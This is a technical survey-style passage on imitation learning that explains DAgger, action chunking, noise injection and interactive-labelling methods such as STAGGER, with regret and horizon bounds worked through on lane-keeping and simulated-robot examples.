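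They then used HG-DAgger, in which a person decides when to take over from the novice and the corrections join the training data. For each program and each of five chunk lengths (1, 3, 6, 10 and 15 actions), they started with a novice trained on 200 demonstrations and ran it until it had failed 50 times. An annotator marked the step in each failed run where the novice first made a mistake that led to the failure. They reset the simulation to that step, and the program took over until the task was done. They added 40 successful corrections to the data, retrained the novice and repeated the procedure twice more. This produced 120 corrections for each combination of program and chunk length, and one annotator marked 1,500 failed runs in total.

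The best chunk length didn't noticeably change for novices that copied the program with memory, and got slightly shorter for the others. The corrections mostly fixed clumsy failures, such as missing the hole or losing the leg while screwing it in. They didn't fix novices that stood idle or kept lining up the leg without ever inserting it. The demonstrations already contain those states, sometimes labeled "wait" and sometimes "go on", and a correction from the same program adds another conflicting label.

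Zeng and colleagues conclude that the expert's memory affects the best chunk length more than drift does. Late takeovers don't explain why the corrections had only a weak effect, because the annotator could rewind to the first mistake, which nobody supervising a real robot can do. But the two experiments on drift cover a single task, and they measure how the best chunk length changes, not what share of the failures drift causes.

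Their result conflicts with one from Zhang and colleagues, who found that slightly longer chunks sharply raised success on Tool Hang, even though the novice saw the full state and the expert was a deterministic program without memory. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the novice may have had too few demonstrations. They also suggest that the expert, which succeeded only about 70 percent of the time, may have looked like one with memory because only its successful runs were kept. The second explanation is hard to accept, because the state determines this expert's action, so discarding failed runs changes which states appear in the data but not the action taken in each.

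The first explanation fits better. Zhang and colleagues used 50 and 100 demonstrations, and the novices of Zeng and colleagues also needed chunks at 100. It would also explain why Lazzati and colleagues, across 90 tasks with 50 demonstrations each, saw little relation between how much a task's demonstrations depended on memory and how much chunks helped. Drift probably causes a large part of the failures when a robot has learned from a hundred demonstrations or fewer. With several hundred, and an expert who pauses and hesitates as people do, many of the remaining failures come from a lack of memory, which more data about recovery won't fix.

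Giving the novice more past images can fix this. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, novices that received 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2 percent success, compared with 90.6 percent for the best novice with two images. But adding images also brings the risk described earlier for the car that brakes because it was braking. In one version of a block-pushing task, success fell considerably as Zeng and colleagues added images.

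### Noise while the expert demonstrates

Noise injection, unlike chunking, changes the training data. While the expert drives, a computer adds small random pushes to the steering. These move the car slightly off its path, and the expert's next actions show how to get back. The recordings then include states around the expert's usual path, each labeled with the action the expert chose, and the novice never has to drive to collect them.

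If the noise is too weak it adds little, and if it's too strong the demonstrations cover states the novice would never reach. DART, the 2017 method of Laskey and colleagues, chooses the noise by training a novice on the first demonstrations and comparing its actions with the expert's in the same states. The differences determine the shape of the noise, and a guess at the final novice's total error determines its strength. The expert then demonstrates again under the new noise, and the cycle repeats.

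Four people used DART to train a Toyota robot to reach for objects in clutter, and the robot did 62 percent better on average than with plain cloning. In a simulation of a walking humanoid, DART's noise lowered the expert's score by only 5 percent during training, while the policies DAgger ran scored 80 percent below the expert. This difference matters if a low score means damage to the robot. The analysis assumes that the noise doesn't change what the expert intends to do, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people. A driver who feels the wheel twitch, for example, might well slow down.

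Zhang and colleagues prove that one round of demonstrations with noise of a fixed strength can be enough, even if the system is unstable without control. The expert has to keep it stable, and the system and the policies have to be smooth. Two details of the recipe matter:

- The recording stores the action the expert intended, without the noise. Otherwise the novice would learn to copy the random pushes.
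- Some of the runs have no noise at all. In a nonlinear system, random pushes don't cancel out exactly, so the noisy runs center on a slightly different path. A novice trained only on them can keep an error that depends on the strength of the noise, however well it fits the data.

The proof also doesn't require data in every direction. Noise in the steering moves the car in the same directions as steering errors would, and farthest in those where the system magnifies such errors. It leaves other directions uncovered, but small steering errors don't take the car there either. On a simulated running cheetah, strong enough fixed noise did about as well as methods that return to the expert for several rounds. Zeng and colleagues tried this method on their program with memory. Some noise levels raised the success rate, but the best chunk length didn't clearly change. They don't consider this a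 clean test because the noise can also make the program's plan harder to infer.

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (Wang and Kantor, 2026) adds the noise after the expert has finished. It starts from recorded HG-DAgger corrections, so it still needs a supervisor at first, though a path-planning program served as the supervisor in the experiments. The method estimates the novice's typical error offline, by comparing the novice's predictions with the recorded corrections and by letting a simulated robot follow a blend of the two. It then places new states at about that distance from each correction, and a simple controller computes a smooth path back. As with Pomerleau's shifted road images, the label comes from a formula, so the label is right only if the short path back is clear of obstacles.

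For a simulated three-jointed arm among obstacles, plain cloning succeeded in 68.0 percent of runs. HG-DAgger succeeded in 79.9 percent after one round and 87.3 percent after five, and the added noise raised these rates to 82.0 and 89.3 percent. The best fixed noise level did equally well, but finding it required a search over several levels. The best level also fell as the novice improved, from between 8 and 16 typical movement steps in the first round to between 2 and 4 by the fourth.

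In a more realistic simulation, where a robot reaches for a lever inside an engine, HG-DAgger alone did not improve on cloning's 58 percent success rate. Most failures were collisions within the first second, so the corrections covered little of what went wrong. With noise added to the same corrections, success was 68.8 percent after one round and 63.4 percent after two. Each figure comes from three repetitions and has a standard error of more than 4 points, so the gain over cloning after two rounds could be chance.

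### States that noise misses

Noise covers states near the expert's path, but a novice can stray much farther from it. Suppose each random push moves the car sideways by about 1 centimeter. After 20 independent pushes, the car is typically 4 or 5 centimeters off because many of the pushes cancel out, and the expert will have corrected part of that. A novice that errs by 1 centimeter in the same direction at every step is 20 centimeters off after 20 steps. The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues applies to a novice that already follows the expert closely and is of little use for one that doesn't.

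Stronger noise would take the expert farther from its usual path, but it would also spoil the demonstrations and be dangerous on a real road. Even then, the demonstrations would miss some states. Small pushes to the wheel don't put an expert on the wrong road at a fork, and a slightly mistimed jump by the *Mario* planner doesn't show how to get away from an obstacle.

The demonstrations also lack other people's reactions to the novice's mistakes. If a novice hesitates at a junction, the driver behind may start to overtake. The expert doesn't hesitate there, even when the steering is disturbed, so this situation comes up only when the novice is driving.

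## DAgger: labelling the states the novice reaches

The training data includes other drivers' reactions to a hesitating novice only if the novice drives. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) therefore gives the novice control while the expert supplies the right action for each state the car reaches. Ross and Bagnell had tried two versions of this idea in 2010. Forward training uses a separate policy for each time step, so a one-minute drive with ten decisions a second needs 600 policies, trained one after another. SMILe produces a random mixture of the policies from all its training rounds, so the bad ones still choose some of the actions. Ross and colleagues designed DAgger to produce a single policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

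### The algorithm, line by line

The algorithm runs for N rounds. The novice in round i is π̂_i.

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any policy π̂_1.
2. In round i, form the driving policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i. At each step, a random draw picks the expert's action with probability β_i and the novice's otherwise.
3. Let π_i drive one or more runs of T steps.
4. Pair every state on these runs with the action the expert would take there, whichever of the two was driving.
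5. Add the new pairs to D and keep all the old ones.
6. Train the next novice, π̂_{i+1}, on the whole of D by ordinary supervised learning.
7. After the last round, return the novice that does best in validation.

Round 1 normally uses β_1 = 1, so the expert drives alone, as in an ordinary demonstration, and no starting policy is needed. From round 2 on, the simplest version sets β to 0, and the novice does all the driving. β can also shrink gradually, for example by half in each round. Ross and colleagues require only that its average over all rounds tends to zero. Some help from the expert stops an early novice, which makes many mistakes, from filling the dataset with states that later novices will never reach. But Wang and Kantor note that constant switching between two drivers makes it hard for a human expert to give good corrections.

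The expert labels every state on the run, including those where the novice is doing well. As Santana describes it, the expert indicates whether they agree with the novice's action and, if not, what the right action would have been. Unless the random draw picks the expert, the car carries out the novice's action even if the expert disagrees, and the run continues from the resulting state.

Validation has to consist of runs in which each novice drives, since held-back demonstrations don't reveal the effect of the shift.

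### Two rounds with the lane-keeping car

In a simple example, the state is the car's distance x from the center of the lane, in centimeters to the right, and the action is how far the car moves sideways in one step. The expert removes a tenth of any offset at each step, so the correct action is −x/10. The novice's action is wx + b, and training has to find w and b.

In round 1 the expert drives for a minute and stays at the center. All 600 pairs have an offset and an action of about 0. They contain no information about w, because x never varies. Suppose training leaves w at 0 and b slightly wrong, at 1 centimeter to the right. The novice's squared error on the expert's states is then 1.

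In round 2 the novice drives alone. It moves 1 centimeter to the right at every step, so it is 10 centimeters off after one second and 50 after five. After nine seconds, at 90 centimeters, it crosses the edge of the lane. The expert's labels at these three points are 1, 5 and 9 centimeters to the left, but the novice is driving, so the car keeps moving right. Over the nine seconds the novice's squared error averages about 36, compared with 1 on the expert's states.

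The next novice trains on all 1,200 pairs. The offsets now vary, and the labels show that w should be −0.1. Suppose the error of 1 centimeter to the right remains. The car then drifts to 10 centimeters, where the correction x/10 cancels the error, and stays there. The error per step is as large as before, but it no longer builds up.

Round 2 was also wasteful. If nobody stops the simulation, the car is 6 meters from the center at the end of the minute, and 510 of the 600 new images show it outside its lane. With β_2 = 0.5, the expert's actions would have pulled the car back about half the time, keeping it about 10 centimeters from the center. All the new images would show the lane, but none would show the car half a meter off. A neural network might not extrapolate from 10 centimeters to 50, although a straight line can.

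### Regret

DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the theory of repeated decisions whose consequences become known only afterwards. Suppose a commuter picks a route to work every morning and hears on the radio every evening how long each route would have taken. The commuter's regret is the average delay so far minus the average delay on the single route that, in hindsight, was best overall. A no-regret algorithm is a way of choosing that brings this difference down to zero in the long run, whatever the traffic does. For policies π_1, …, π_N and a loss ℓ_i in round i, the condition is

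(1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π_i) − min_π (1/N) Σ ℓ_i(π) ≤ γ_N, where γ_N goes to 0 as N grows.

An obvious strategy is "follow the leader", which means taking the route with the smallest total delay so far. It can fail badly. Suppose route A has a delay of 30 minutes on the first day and route B has none. From day 2 on, one route has an hour's delay each day, alternating between the two and starting with B. The commuter takes B on day 2 and loses an hour. A now has the smaller total, so the commuter takes A on day 3 and loses another hour, and so on every day. Staying on either route would have meant an average delay of about half an hour a day.

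The strategy works if the choice is a number, or a list of numbers, and the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. The sum of n such losses curves so steeply around its minimum that one more loss can move the minimum by only about 1/n. The leader therefore changes less and less as n grows, and the average regret shrinks roughly like (ln N)/N. For a linear steering formula, the squared error plus a small penalty on large parameters is strongly convex.

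### From low regret to a good driver

Ross and colleagues treat each round of DAgger as one day of this game. The loss for round i is a policy's average error on the states the car reached in that round:

ℓ_i(π) = E[ℓ(s, π)], where s follows d_{π_i}.

Training on the whole dataset minimizes the sum of the losses from all rounds so far, which makes DAgger a follow-the-leader algorithm. If the novice does all the driving, its loss in round i is its error on the states it reached itself. The car's owner cares about this error, and cloning can't minimize it directly.

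Let ε_N be the error of the single best policy in hindsight, averaged over the states from all N rounds. Low regret then means that the novices' average error on their own states is at most ε_N + γ_N. At least one novice must do no worse than this average, so its error on the states it reaches is also at most ε_N + γ_N. With ε_N = 0.01 and γ_N = 0.005, for example, at least one novice errs on no more than 1.5 percent of the steps it drives. Ross and colleagues add that picking a novice at random for each run gives the same guarantee on average.

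If the expert drives some of the time, the states no longer come from the novice alone, and the bound needs an extra term. With T = 600 and 20 rounds, if the expert drives only in round 1, this term is a tenth of the largest possible loss. If β, the expert's share of the driving, halves each round, the term is 1.1 times the largest possible loss, so the bound guarantees nothing. Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, don't mix expert and novice driving because the original bound is better without it.

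Without a strongly convex loss, regret may not vanish. A count of disagreements with the expert isn't strongly convex, because a tiny change in a parameter can flip an action from right to wrong. In *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification*, Li and Zhang (2022) prove that with this count as the loss, no method that picks its policies from the novice's model class can guarantee vanishing regret. In the tasks they construct, the learner does badly whatever it picks, as with the commuter's two routes. Every available policy disagrees with the expert on most of the states it reaches itself, but one of them is right on at least half of the pooled states.

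They get around this by assigning a weight to each policy and drawing a new policy at every step of a run. The loss is then a linear function of the weights, and known algorithms make the average regret shrink in proportion to 1/√N. Drawing one policy at the start and keeping it for the whole run would not help. In practice, most people minimize a convex stand-in for the number of disagreements. Li and Zhang warn that when the model class doesn't contain the expert's policy, minimizing the stand-in can produce a very different policy from the one with the fewest disagreements.

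### From mistakes to cost

So far the guarantee covers only how often the novice disagrees with the expert, and a disagreement may be harmless or fatal. Ross and colleagues connect the two with the recoverability u, the most that one mistake can cost if the expert then takes over. If ε is the novice's rate of disagreement on its own runs, then

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε.

The proof hands the car from the novice to the expert at every possible moment and compares neighboring cases.

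1. Let π_{1:t} be the driver that uses the novice for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. Then π_{1:0} is the expert alone and π_{1:T} is the novice alone.
2. The difference J(π) − J(π*) is the sum, over t from 1 to T, of J(π_{1:t}) − J(π_{1:t−1}). All the intermediate terms cancel.
3. Compare π_{1:t} with π_{1:t−1}. The novice drives up to step t − 1 in both cases, so the car arrives at step t in a state that the novice itself reaches. One case then uses the novice's action and the other the expert's. From step t + 1 on, the expert drives in both.
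4. If the two actions are the same, so are the costs. If they differ, the cost rises by at most u. With ε_t as the chance of a disagreement at step t, the difference is at most uε_t.
5. The ε_t average to ε, so they add up to Tε, and the total is at most uTε.

The proof assumes that the expert takes over after each mistake, so a mistake adds at most u to the total cost, rather than up to T as in the proof for cloning. Training doesn't require these handovers. But the proof sums over every step, so it needs the expert's label at every state the novice visits, a condition that fails when a human labels only some of them.

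Suppose T = 600 and ε = 0.001. If the cost is the number of disagreements, u is 1, because the expert never disagrees with itself after taking over. The bound is 0.6 extra disagreements per run. If the cost is time outside the lane and the expert needs up to two seconds to bring the car back, u is 20 and the bound is 12 steps. If the car can go over a cliff in the first second, u is close to 600 and the bound is about 360 steps, the same as the T²ε bound for cloning.

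In the small tasks that Spencer and colleagues use to compare methods, DAgger's cost is of order Tε if the expert can recover from a mistake in one step and kTε if it needs k steps. The cost can grow to T²ε, like that of cloning, only if no action can undo the mistake.

No method of querying the expert can remove this limit. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) considers tasks with a finite number of states, |S|. For every learner, there is a task on which its expected shortfall after n runs is at least of order |S|T²/n, even if it can query the expert at every state it visits. In these tasks, a learner that reaches an unfamiliar state doesn't know what the expert would do there or where any action leads, and a wrong guess spoils the rest of the run. Cloning achieves this rate when the expert is deterministic. *Is Behavior Cloning All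 You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) gives DAgger's guarantee in a similar form, with a shortfall proportional to uT/n after n runs. This guarantee also equals the standard one for cloning when u = T.

The two bounds also use different values of ε, because cloning's is measured on the expert's runs and DAgger's on the novice's, which are often more varied and harder to fit. For instance, a linear formula might disagree with the driver at 0.1 percent of steps near the center of the lane but at 1 percent of steps on its own runs. With T = 600 and u = 60, T²ε and uTε are then both 360. DAgger's bound is lower only if the reduction from T to u outweighs the increase in ε.

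### What the theorem guarantees

Ross and colleagues combine the two results. Suppose the loss is bounded, strongly convex and never smaller than the chance of a disagreement. Suppose also that each round contains unlimited runs. Then after about uT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, at least one novice π̂ in the sequence satisfies

J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + O(1),

where O(1) is an amount that doesn't grow with T. The good novice need not be the last one, and most of the others may be poor.

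More rounds reduce the regret, but they don't bring ε_N to zero. ε_N is the error of the best policy in the novice's model class on the states from every round, including those the worst early novices reached. If the novice is linear and no linear policy can steer correctly both at the center of the lane and in a field beside the road, ε_N stays high however many labels the expert provides.

The theorem also requires far more rounds than are used in practice. For the one-minute drive, uT is 600 with u = 1 and 12,000 with u = 20. If each round has only a few runs instead of unlimited data, the theorem requires on the order of u²T² rounds, which is 360,000 for u = 1. These figures leave out constant factors, and Ross and colleagues expect that a finer analysis would lower the u²T² figure. Still, their experiments used 20 rounds, and the theorem doesn't explain why so few were enough. *Physical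 AI* (2026), a survey, likewise describes DAgger's bounds as dependent on the no-regret assumptions and on the loss the novice can achieve at the states it visits, not as a guarantee for finite data.

The condition on the loss is also a problem for steering, because the novice's steering angle almost always differs from the expert's, even if the squared error is tiny. The theorem then guarantees only a low squared error on the novice's own runs. That is better than a low error on the expert's runs, but it implies little time outside the lane only if the loss is at least as large as the true cost. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, because their loss isn't convex in their parameters, although DAgger has often worked well with them.

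### When later policies get worse

Engineers usually keep the last novice, which has trained on the most data, because finding the best one takes many extra test drives. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, study a family of methods that includes DAgger and use a two-step counterexample to show that keeping the last novice can go wrong.

The state starts at 0. The novice has a single parameter x, which it uses as its action in both steps. The first action moves the state to θx, where θ measures how strongly the system reacts. The loss is the squared difference between the second action and the state at that point. The expert always chooses an action equal to the state, so the state stays at 0 and the loss is zero. The same is true of a novice with x = 0.

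Suppose the first novice is slightly off, with x = 1 in some small unit, and θ is 10. The state moves to 10, so the expert's label is 10 and the next novice uses x = 10. This moves the state to 100. The best fit to the labels 10 and 100 is their average, 55, which moves the state to 550, and so on. With θ = 0.5, the same procedure approaches the perfect policy:

| Round | x with θ = 10 | Cost | x with θ = 0.5 | Cost |
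|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 0.063 |
| 3 | 55 | 245,025 | 0.375 | 0.035 |
| 4 | 220 | 3,920,400 | 0.313 | 0.024 |

With θ = 10, each round of training makes the novice worse, even though every label is correct and the model class contains a perfect policy. This is consistent with the theorem of Ross and colleagues. No single x is close to 10, 100 and 550 at once, so ε_N is very large, and a policy can have low regret relative to that benchmark and still perform badly. The example is artificial, since a novice that could see the state would copy it.

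Cheng and Boots also derive a general condition based on θ, the sensitivity of the training problem to a change in the policy that drives, divided by the curvature of the loss. If θ is below 1, the novices converge, and the last novice's excess error falls at least as fast as N^(2(θ−1)), up to a constant factor. Some tasks converge no faster, so this bound can't be improved in general. At this rate, with θ = 0.9, cutting the excess error to a tenth takes 100,000 times as many rounds. If θ is above 1, the novices diverge on some tasks.

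One remedy is to let the expert keep choosing a fixed share of the actions, which makes the visited states less sensitive to the novice. For long tasks, the analysis requires a very high share. With θ = 2 and T = 600, the expert would have to choose 99.9 percent of the actions. A better remedy is to add a penalty that increases the curvature of the loss, such as the novice's error on the expert's own runs. For θ = 2, this penalty needs slightly more weight than the original loss. This means the engineer continues training on plenty of ordinary demonstrations and can then keep the last novice. However, the part of the error due to the limited model may grow, in this case to roughly double.

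Lee and colleagues trace the problem to the original proof's use of static regret, which compares all the novices with one fixed policy on the pooled states. A car that mostly follows lanes and occasionally has to avoid a collision could have low static regret and still be bad at avoiding collisions. Dynamic regret is a stricter measure that compares each novice with the best policy for the states that novice reaches, so irrelevant states from early rounds don't count. Lee and colleagues prove that when θ is below 1, exactly one policy is unbeaten on the states it reaches itself. DAgger's novices converge to this policy, and their average dynamic regret goes to zero.

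Lee and colleagues also looked for failures in simulation, using linear regression as the novice. In one task, a cart balances a pole by moving left or right with pushes of a fixed force. With a force of 2, DAgger's novices ended up about as good as the supervisor. With a force of 10, their performance jumped up and down from round to round. The same happened with a walking robot after they made its controls five times stronger. Adding a penalty on large parameters, with a strength that adapted during training, steadied DAgger in both tasks. It also steadied a hopping robot, but the robot then covered less distance on average, because too strong a penalty favors small parameters over good imitation. Lee and colleagues chose these settings to produce instability, so the results show that it can happen with DAgger but not how often.

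### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and a reading task, running each method for 20 rounds. All the novices were linear models, so the results are now mainly of historical interest.

In the racing game *Super Tux Kart*, a human expert gave the correct joystick position for each image. The novice computed its steering five times a second from the colors of a picture shrunk to 25 by 19 pixels. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off anywhere, but even this worst mistake was recoverable because the game puts the kart back in the middle of the track. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 images. SMILe did somewhat better than cloning but still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds. DAgger almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15, which took about 50 minutes of driving.

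In *Super Mario Bros.*, the planning program supplied 100,000 labels over the 20 rounds, which would take a person about 28 hours at one second each. Ross and colleagues measured how far Mario got in stages averaging about 4,250 units long. When the expert controlled Mario only in the first round, DAgger reached 2,980. When β halved each round, it reached 3,030, although in theory, less mixing is better. Ross and colleagues suggest that without the expert's help, the early novices were stuck at the same obstacle for long periods and filled the dataset with almost identical images. When β fell by only a tenth each round, DAgger learned much more slowly and was still improving at the end.

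The *Mario* experiment also gives some evidence for keeping the old data. An extreme version of SEARN, an earlier method by Daumé and colleagues, was unstable in this game. In that version, each new policy completely replaces the last one and trains only on the states the last one reached.

The reading task used about 6,600 handwritten words with 52,000 letters. The novice read each word from left to right and used its previous guess as an input for the next letter, and the correct letters served as the expert's labels. A program that read each letter separately got 82 percent right. Cloning, which always had the correct previous letter during training, got 83.6 percent, and DAgger got 85.5 percent. The extreme version of SEARN did about as well as DAgger. Ross and colleagues explain that only a small part of the input, the previous letter, depends on the novice's earlier guesses, so changing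 the policy hardly changes the inputs. Cheng and Boots later proved that the novices converge under this same condition.

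## When interaction is worth more than extra demonstrations

An hour that an expert spends labeling the novice's runs could also go into recording more demonstrations. The bounds so far seem to favor labeling whenever mistakes are easy to repair, because cloning's bound grows with T² and DAgger's with uT. But both bounds start from an error rate ε and leave open how much data it takes to reach that rate. Foster and colleagues worked this out for cloning. Under four assumptions, they found, cloning needs no more runs in the worst case than any interactive method:

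- The expert is deterministic, so the same state always leads to the same action.
- The expert is realizable.
- The novice uses one policy for the whole run, not a separate one for each time step.
- Training minimizes the log loss, which is the sum of log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded pairs. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the novice gives to the expert's action.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the cloned policy then satisfies

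J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2|Π|/δ)/n.

Here n is the number of demonstrated runs, R is the largest possible total cost of a run, and |Π| is the number of policies in the novice's model class. Ignoring constants and δ, the extra cost is at most about R log|Π|/n. A real network has infinitely many possible settings, so other measures of complexity replace log|Π|.

If the cost is the number of steps outside the lane, R equals T, so the bound grows only linearly with the horizon. If a run is scored only as a success or failure, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

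### Counting runs instead of steps

The older argument for quadratic growth has two parts. Training on n demonstrations brings the error rate ε down to about log|Π|/n, and each disagreement can then cost up to R, which over T steps gives RTε. Some tasks reach the first limit and others reach the second. Under the four assumptions, however, no task reaches both at once. A short proof covers the simplest case, in which all the policies are deterministic and training fits the recordings exactly:

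1. Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert at least once in a share p of the expert's runs. The chance that n demonstrations include no such run is (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−pn).
2. Cloning picks a policy that fits every demonstration. With |Π| candidates, the chance that any policy with a share above p gets through is at most |Π|e^(−pn). This equals δ when p = log(|Π|/δ)/n.
3. The two cars from the proof of the T²ε bound stay together until the first disagreement, so the share of runs with a disagreement is the same whether the expert or the novice drives.
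4. A run without a disagreement costs the same as the expert's, and any other run costs at most R more. The extra cost is therefore at most Rp.

With a million candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, p is about 1.7 percent. For a one-minute drive with R = T = 600, the extra cost is at most about 10 steps. The older argument gives a bound of about 6,000 steps, ten times the length of the run, because it also sets ε to 1.7 percent and counts each disagreement as if it had ruined a separate run. An ε that high is possible only if the novice disagrees at all 600 steps of each bad run.

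This is consistent with the example of the fork in the road, where a novice with ε = 0.001 missed the turn in one run out of ten, because that example takes ε as given. If a policy takes the wrong turn at the fork in a tenth of all runs, 50 demonstrations have a 99.5 percent chance of including a run that exposes the error, and a learner with a better candidate will reject that policy.

The log loss matters when training stops short of a perfect fit. The logarithms summed over a run equal the logarithm of the whole run's probability, so this loss scores entire runs. A small leftover error in the log loss adds R times that error to the bound. If training minimizes the number of disagreements instead, a leftover error can add RT times that error, which brings back the quadratic growth.

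Foster and colleagues also prove that interaction can't beat this rate in general. For any n and T, there is a task with two states and u = 1 in which every learner, interactive or not, does worse than the expert by at least a constant times T/n in expectation. For example, suppose a car starts on one of two roads and stays there for the whole run, and one road comes up only once in n runs on average. The rare road has roughly a 37 percent chance of not appearing in n runs, and if it doesn't appear, even an expert sitting beside the novice can't label it. A learner that then guesses wrong on that road makes a mistake at all T steps.

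Interaction keeps its advantage if each time step has its own policy, as in forward training. In that case log|Π| grows in proportion to T, and interaction replaces the factor R with u. But almost all practical systems share one policy across time steps. The bounds are worse for experts who act partly at random, with an extra term that shrinks only as 1/√n. Interaction brings no general improvement there either.

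### Longer runs on Walker2d and BeamRider

To test whether cloning is insensitive to the horizon, Foster and colleagues varied T from 50 to 500 on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and on the Atari game BeamRider. The experts were networks that had learned by trial and error. Each novice started from random weights but had the same architecture as its expert, which made the expert realizable. The researchers rescaled the rewards to keep their total comparable across horizons. For a given number of demonstrations, the novice's shortfall hardly changed on Walker2d as T grew, and it shrank slightly on BeamRider.

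The results were less clear on two other tasks. On longer runs, a car that had to dodge obstacles on a grid did slightly worse, and a small language model that had to close open brackets in the right order did clearly worse. Foster and colleagues attribute this to the experts, which have to be more complex for longer tasks. The size of the experts' network weights, a rough measure of complexity, grew strongly with T for the brackets but only a little for the car.

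The Walker2d and BeamRider results are good evidence that a cloned policy doesn't have to get worse as the horizon grows. They are weaker evidence on whether demonstrations are the better use of an expert's time, because the experiments include no interactive method. A demonstration of 500 steps also contains ten times as many labeled pairs as one of 50 steps, so the number of labels rises with the horizon even though the number of demonstrations is fixed. Foster and colleagues suspect that the extra labels are why BeamRider improved.

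### Paying by the label

Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count labeled states instead of runs. They assign 1 unit of effort to each state-action pair from a demonstration and C units to each answer from an interactive expert. C is at least 1 because stopping to judge a single state is more work than driving through it.

Their algorithm, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per run. The novice drives a full run, the computer picks one of its states at random, the expert gives the right action for that state, and the novice updates at once. After N labels, the final policy picks one of the N novices at random at the start of each run. If the expert is deterministic and realizable, the extra cost is at most about

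uT log|Π|/N.

With the budget for N answers, an engineer could instead collect CN demonstrated pairs (CN/T full runs), which would make cloning's bound RT log|Π|/(CN). STAGGER has the better guarantee when C is below R/u.

Take runs of 1,000 steps with R = T = 1,000 and a recoverability of u = 5. The break-even price is 200 demonstrated pairs per answer. With a million candidate policies, ten steps per second and a target of at most 10 extra bad steps per run, the two bounds without their constants come to:

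| | Cloning | STAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 1,380 by the expert | 6,900 by the novice |
| Labels | 1.38 million | 6,900 |
| Driving time | 38 hours | 192 hours |
| Expert's time at 5 seconds per answer | 38 hours | under 10 hours |

At 20 seconds per answer, the expert's time would be the same for both.

The saving comes from combining few labels per run with states that the novice reached itself. Li and Zhang also analyze a variant that labels every state of the novice's runs, and its guarantee only matches cloning's. Neighboring states in a run are often so similar that the second label adds little to the first. In the task with the two roads, one label for a road is as informative as a thousand. Taking a single pair from each of N demonstrations would not help either, because the older argument would apply again and give RT log|Π|/N.

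Li and Zhang don't count the novice's driving time, which is reasonable in a simulator. On a public road, somebody would have to sit in the car, ready to brake, for all 192 hours in the table, five times as long as they would spend on the demonstrations. STAGGER's advantage also depends entirely on u. If a single mistake can ruin the run, u equals R, the break-even price is 1, and STAGGER's guarantee is never better than cloning's.

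### STAGGER on simulated robots

Li and Zhang compared STAGGER with cloning on four simulated robots, an ant, a hopper, a cheetah and a walker, using runs of 1,000 steps and trained networks as experts. With equal numbers of labels, STAGGER did better than cloning and its results varied less between repetitions. With half as many labels, it still matched or beat cloning on several robots. The gains were largest on the harder tasks and small for the ant and the hopper. For the walker, the results suggest that interaction would be worthwhile even if each label cost three times as much as a label for cloning.

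An advantage of two or three is much smaller than 200, but the 200 came from an invented value of u and compares two worst cases. These robots are also easy to clone. In a follow-up experiment, a budget of 400 labels was enough for the hopper and the ant and 1,200 for the other two, so cloning had the equivalent of about one demonstration at most. With so little room for improvement, we can't tell from this experiment how large the advantage gets on tasks where cloning does poorly. The theory behind STAGGER also covers only discrete actions, while these robots have continuous ones, for which small errors can grow exponentially with the horizon.

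### Starting from demonstrations

An untrained novice may crash before it reaches any state worth labeling. Li and Zhang therefore propose WARM-STAGGER, which discards every policy that disagrees with a set of recorded demonstrations and then runs STAGGER with the rest. They designed a task in which this works far better than using either demonstrations or interactive labels alone.

In this task, the expert walks along the edge of a cliff and occasionally steps onto a safe slope beside it. A wrong step on the edge is fatal, while one on the slope leads to a rest area. The rest area is harmless to anyone who knows the way out, but the expert never goes there.

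Cloning gets no example of how to leave the rest area, so it has to learn the whole slope perfectly. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, it still did poorly when the demonstrations covered 80 percent of the slope. STAGGER's early novices keep falling off the cliff and see little else. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from the demonstrations and the way out of the rest area from a few questions. For S states, it needs on the order of S/T demonstrations, up to logarithmic factors, and a constant number of answers. Cloning can still fail badly with on the order of S demonstrations, and so can STAGGER with on the order of TS answers.

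Li and Zhang built the task to produce this gap, so the size of the gap means little for real robots. On the four simulated robots, the mixture did about as well as STAGGER when an answer cost the same as a demonstrated pair. When an answer cost twice as much, a mixture with a suitable share of demonstrations did best.

### Experts the novice can't copy

So far, we have assumed that the expert is realizable. Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, give several reasons why real experts often aren't. A human driver understands a hand gesture at a junction that the car's software can't interpret. A person pushing a peg into a hole feels the contact, while many robot arms don't. Even two robots of the same model differ slightly through wear. More demonstrations or longer training can't remove the resulting error, which researchers call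 misspecification.

Since such a novice has to make some mistakes, it matters which ones. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that the learner has to act in the environment to find out which mistakes are serious. In their method, the learner does this without further labels from the expert, practicing by trial and error from states in the demonstrations and in other recordings, such as those of less skilled robots. Practicing only from the expert's states can be a waste, because a humanoid robot may learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point and still be unable to get there.

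Misspecification also brings back the factor T in cloning's bound. Foster and colleagues show that if even the best policy in the class disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, cloning that minimizes disagreements performs worse than the expert by up to RT(log|Π|/n + ε), and some tasks reach this limit. As n grows, the bound approaches RTε, or T²ε when R = T. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) conclude that, in the worst case, there is little hope of an efficient algorithm that does substantially better than a factor of order T. They left open whether interaction could overcome this barrier.

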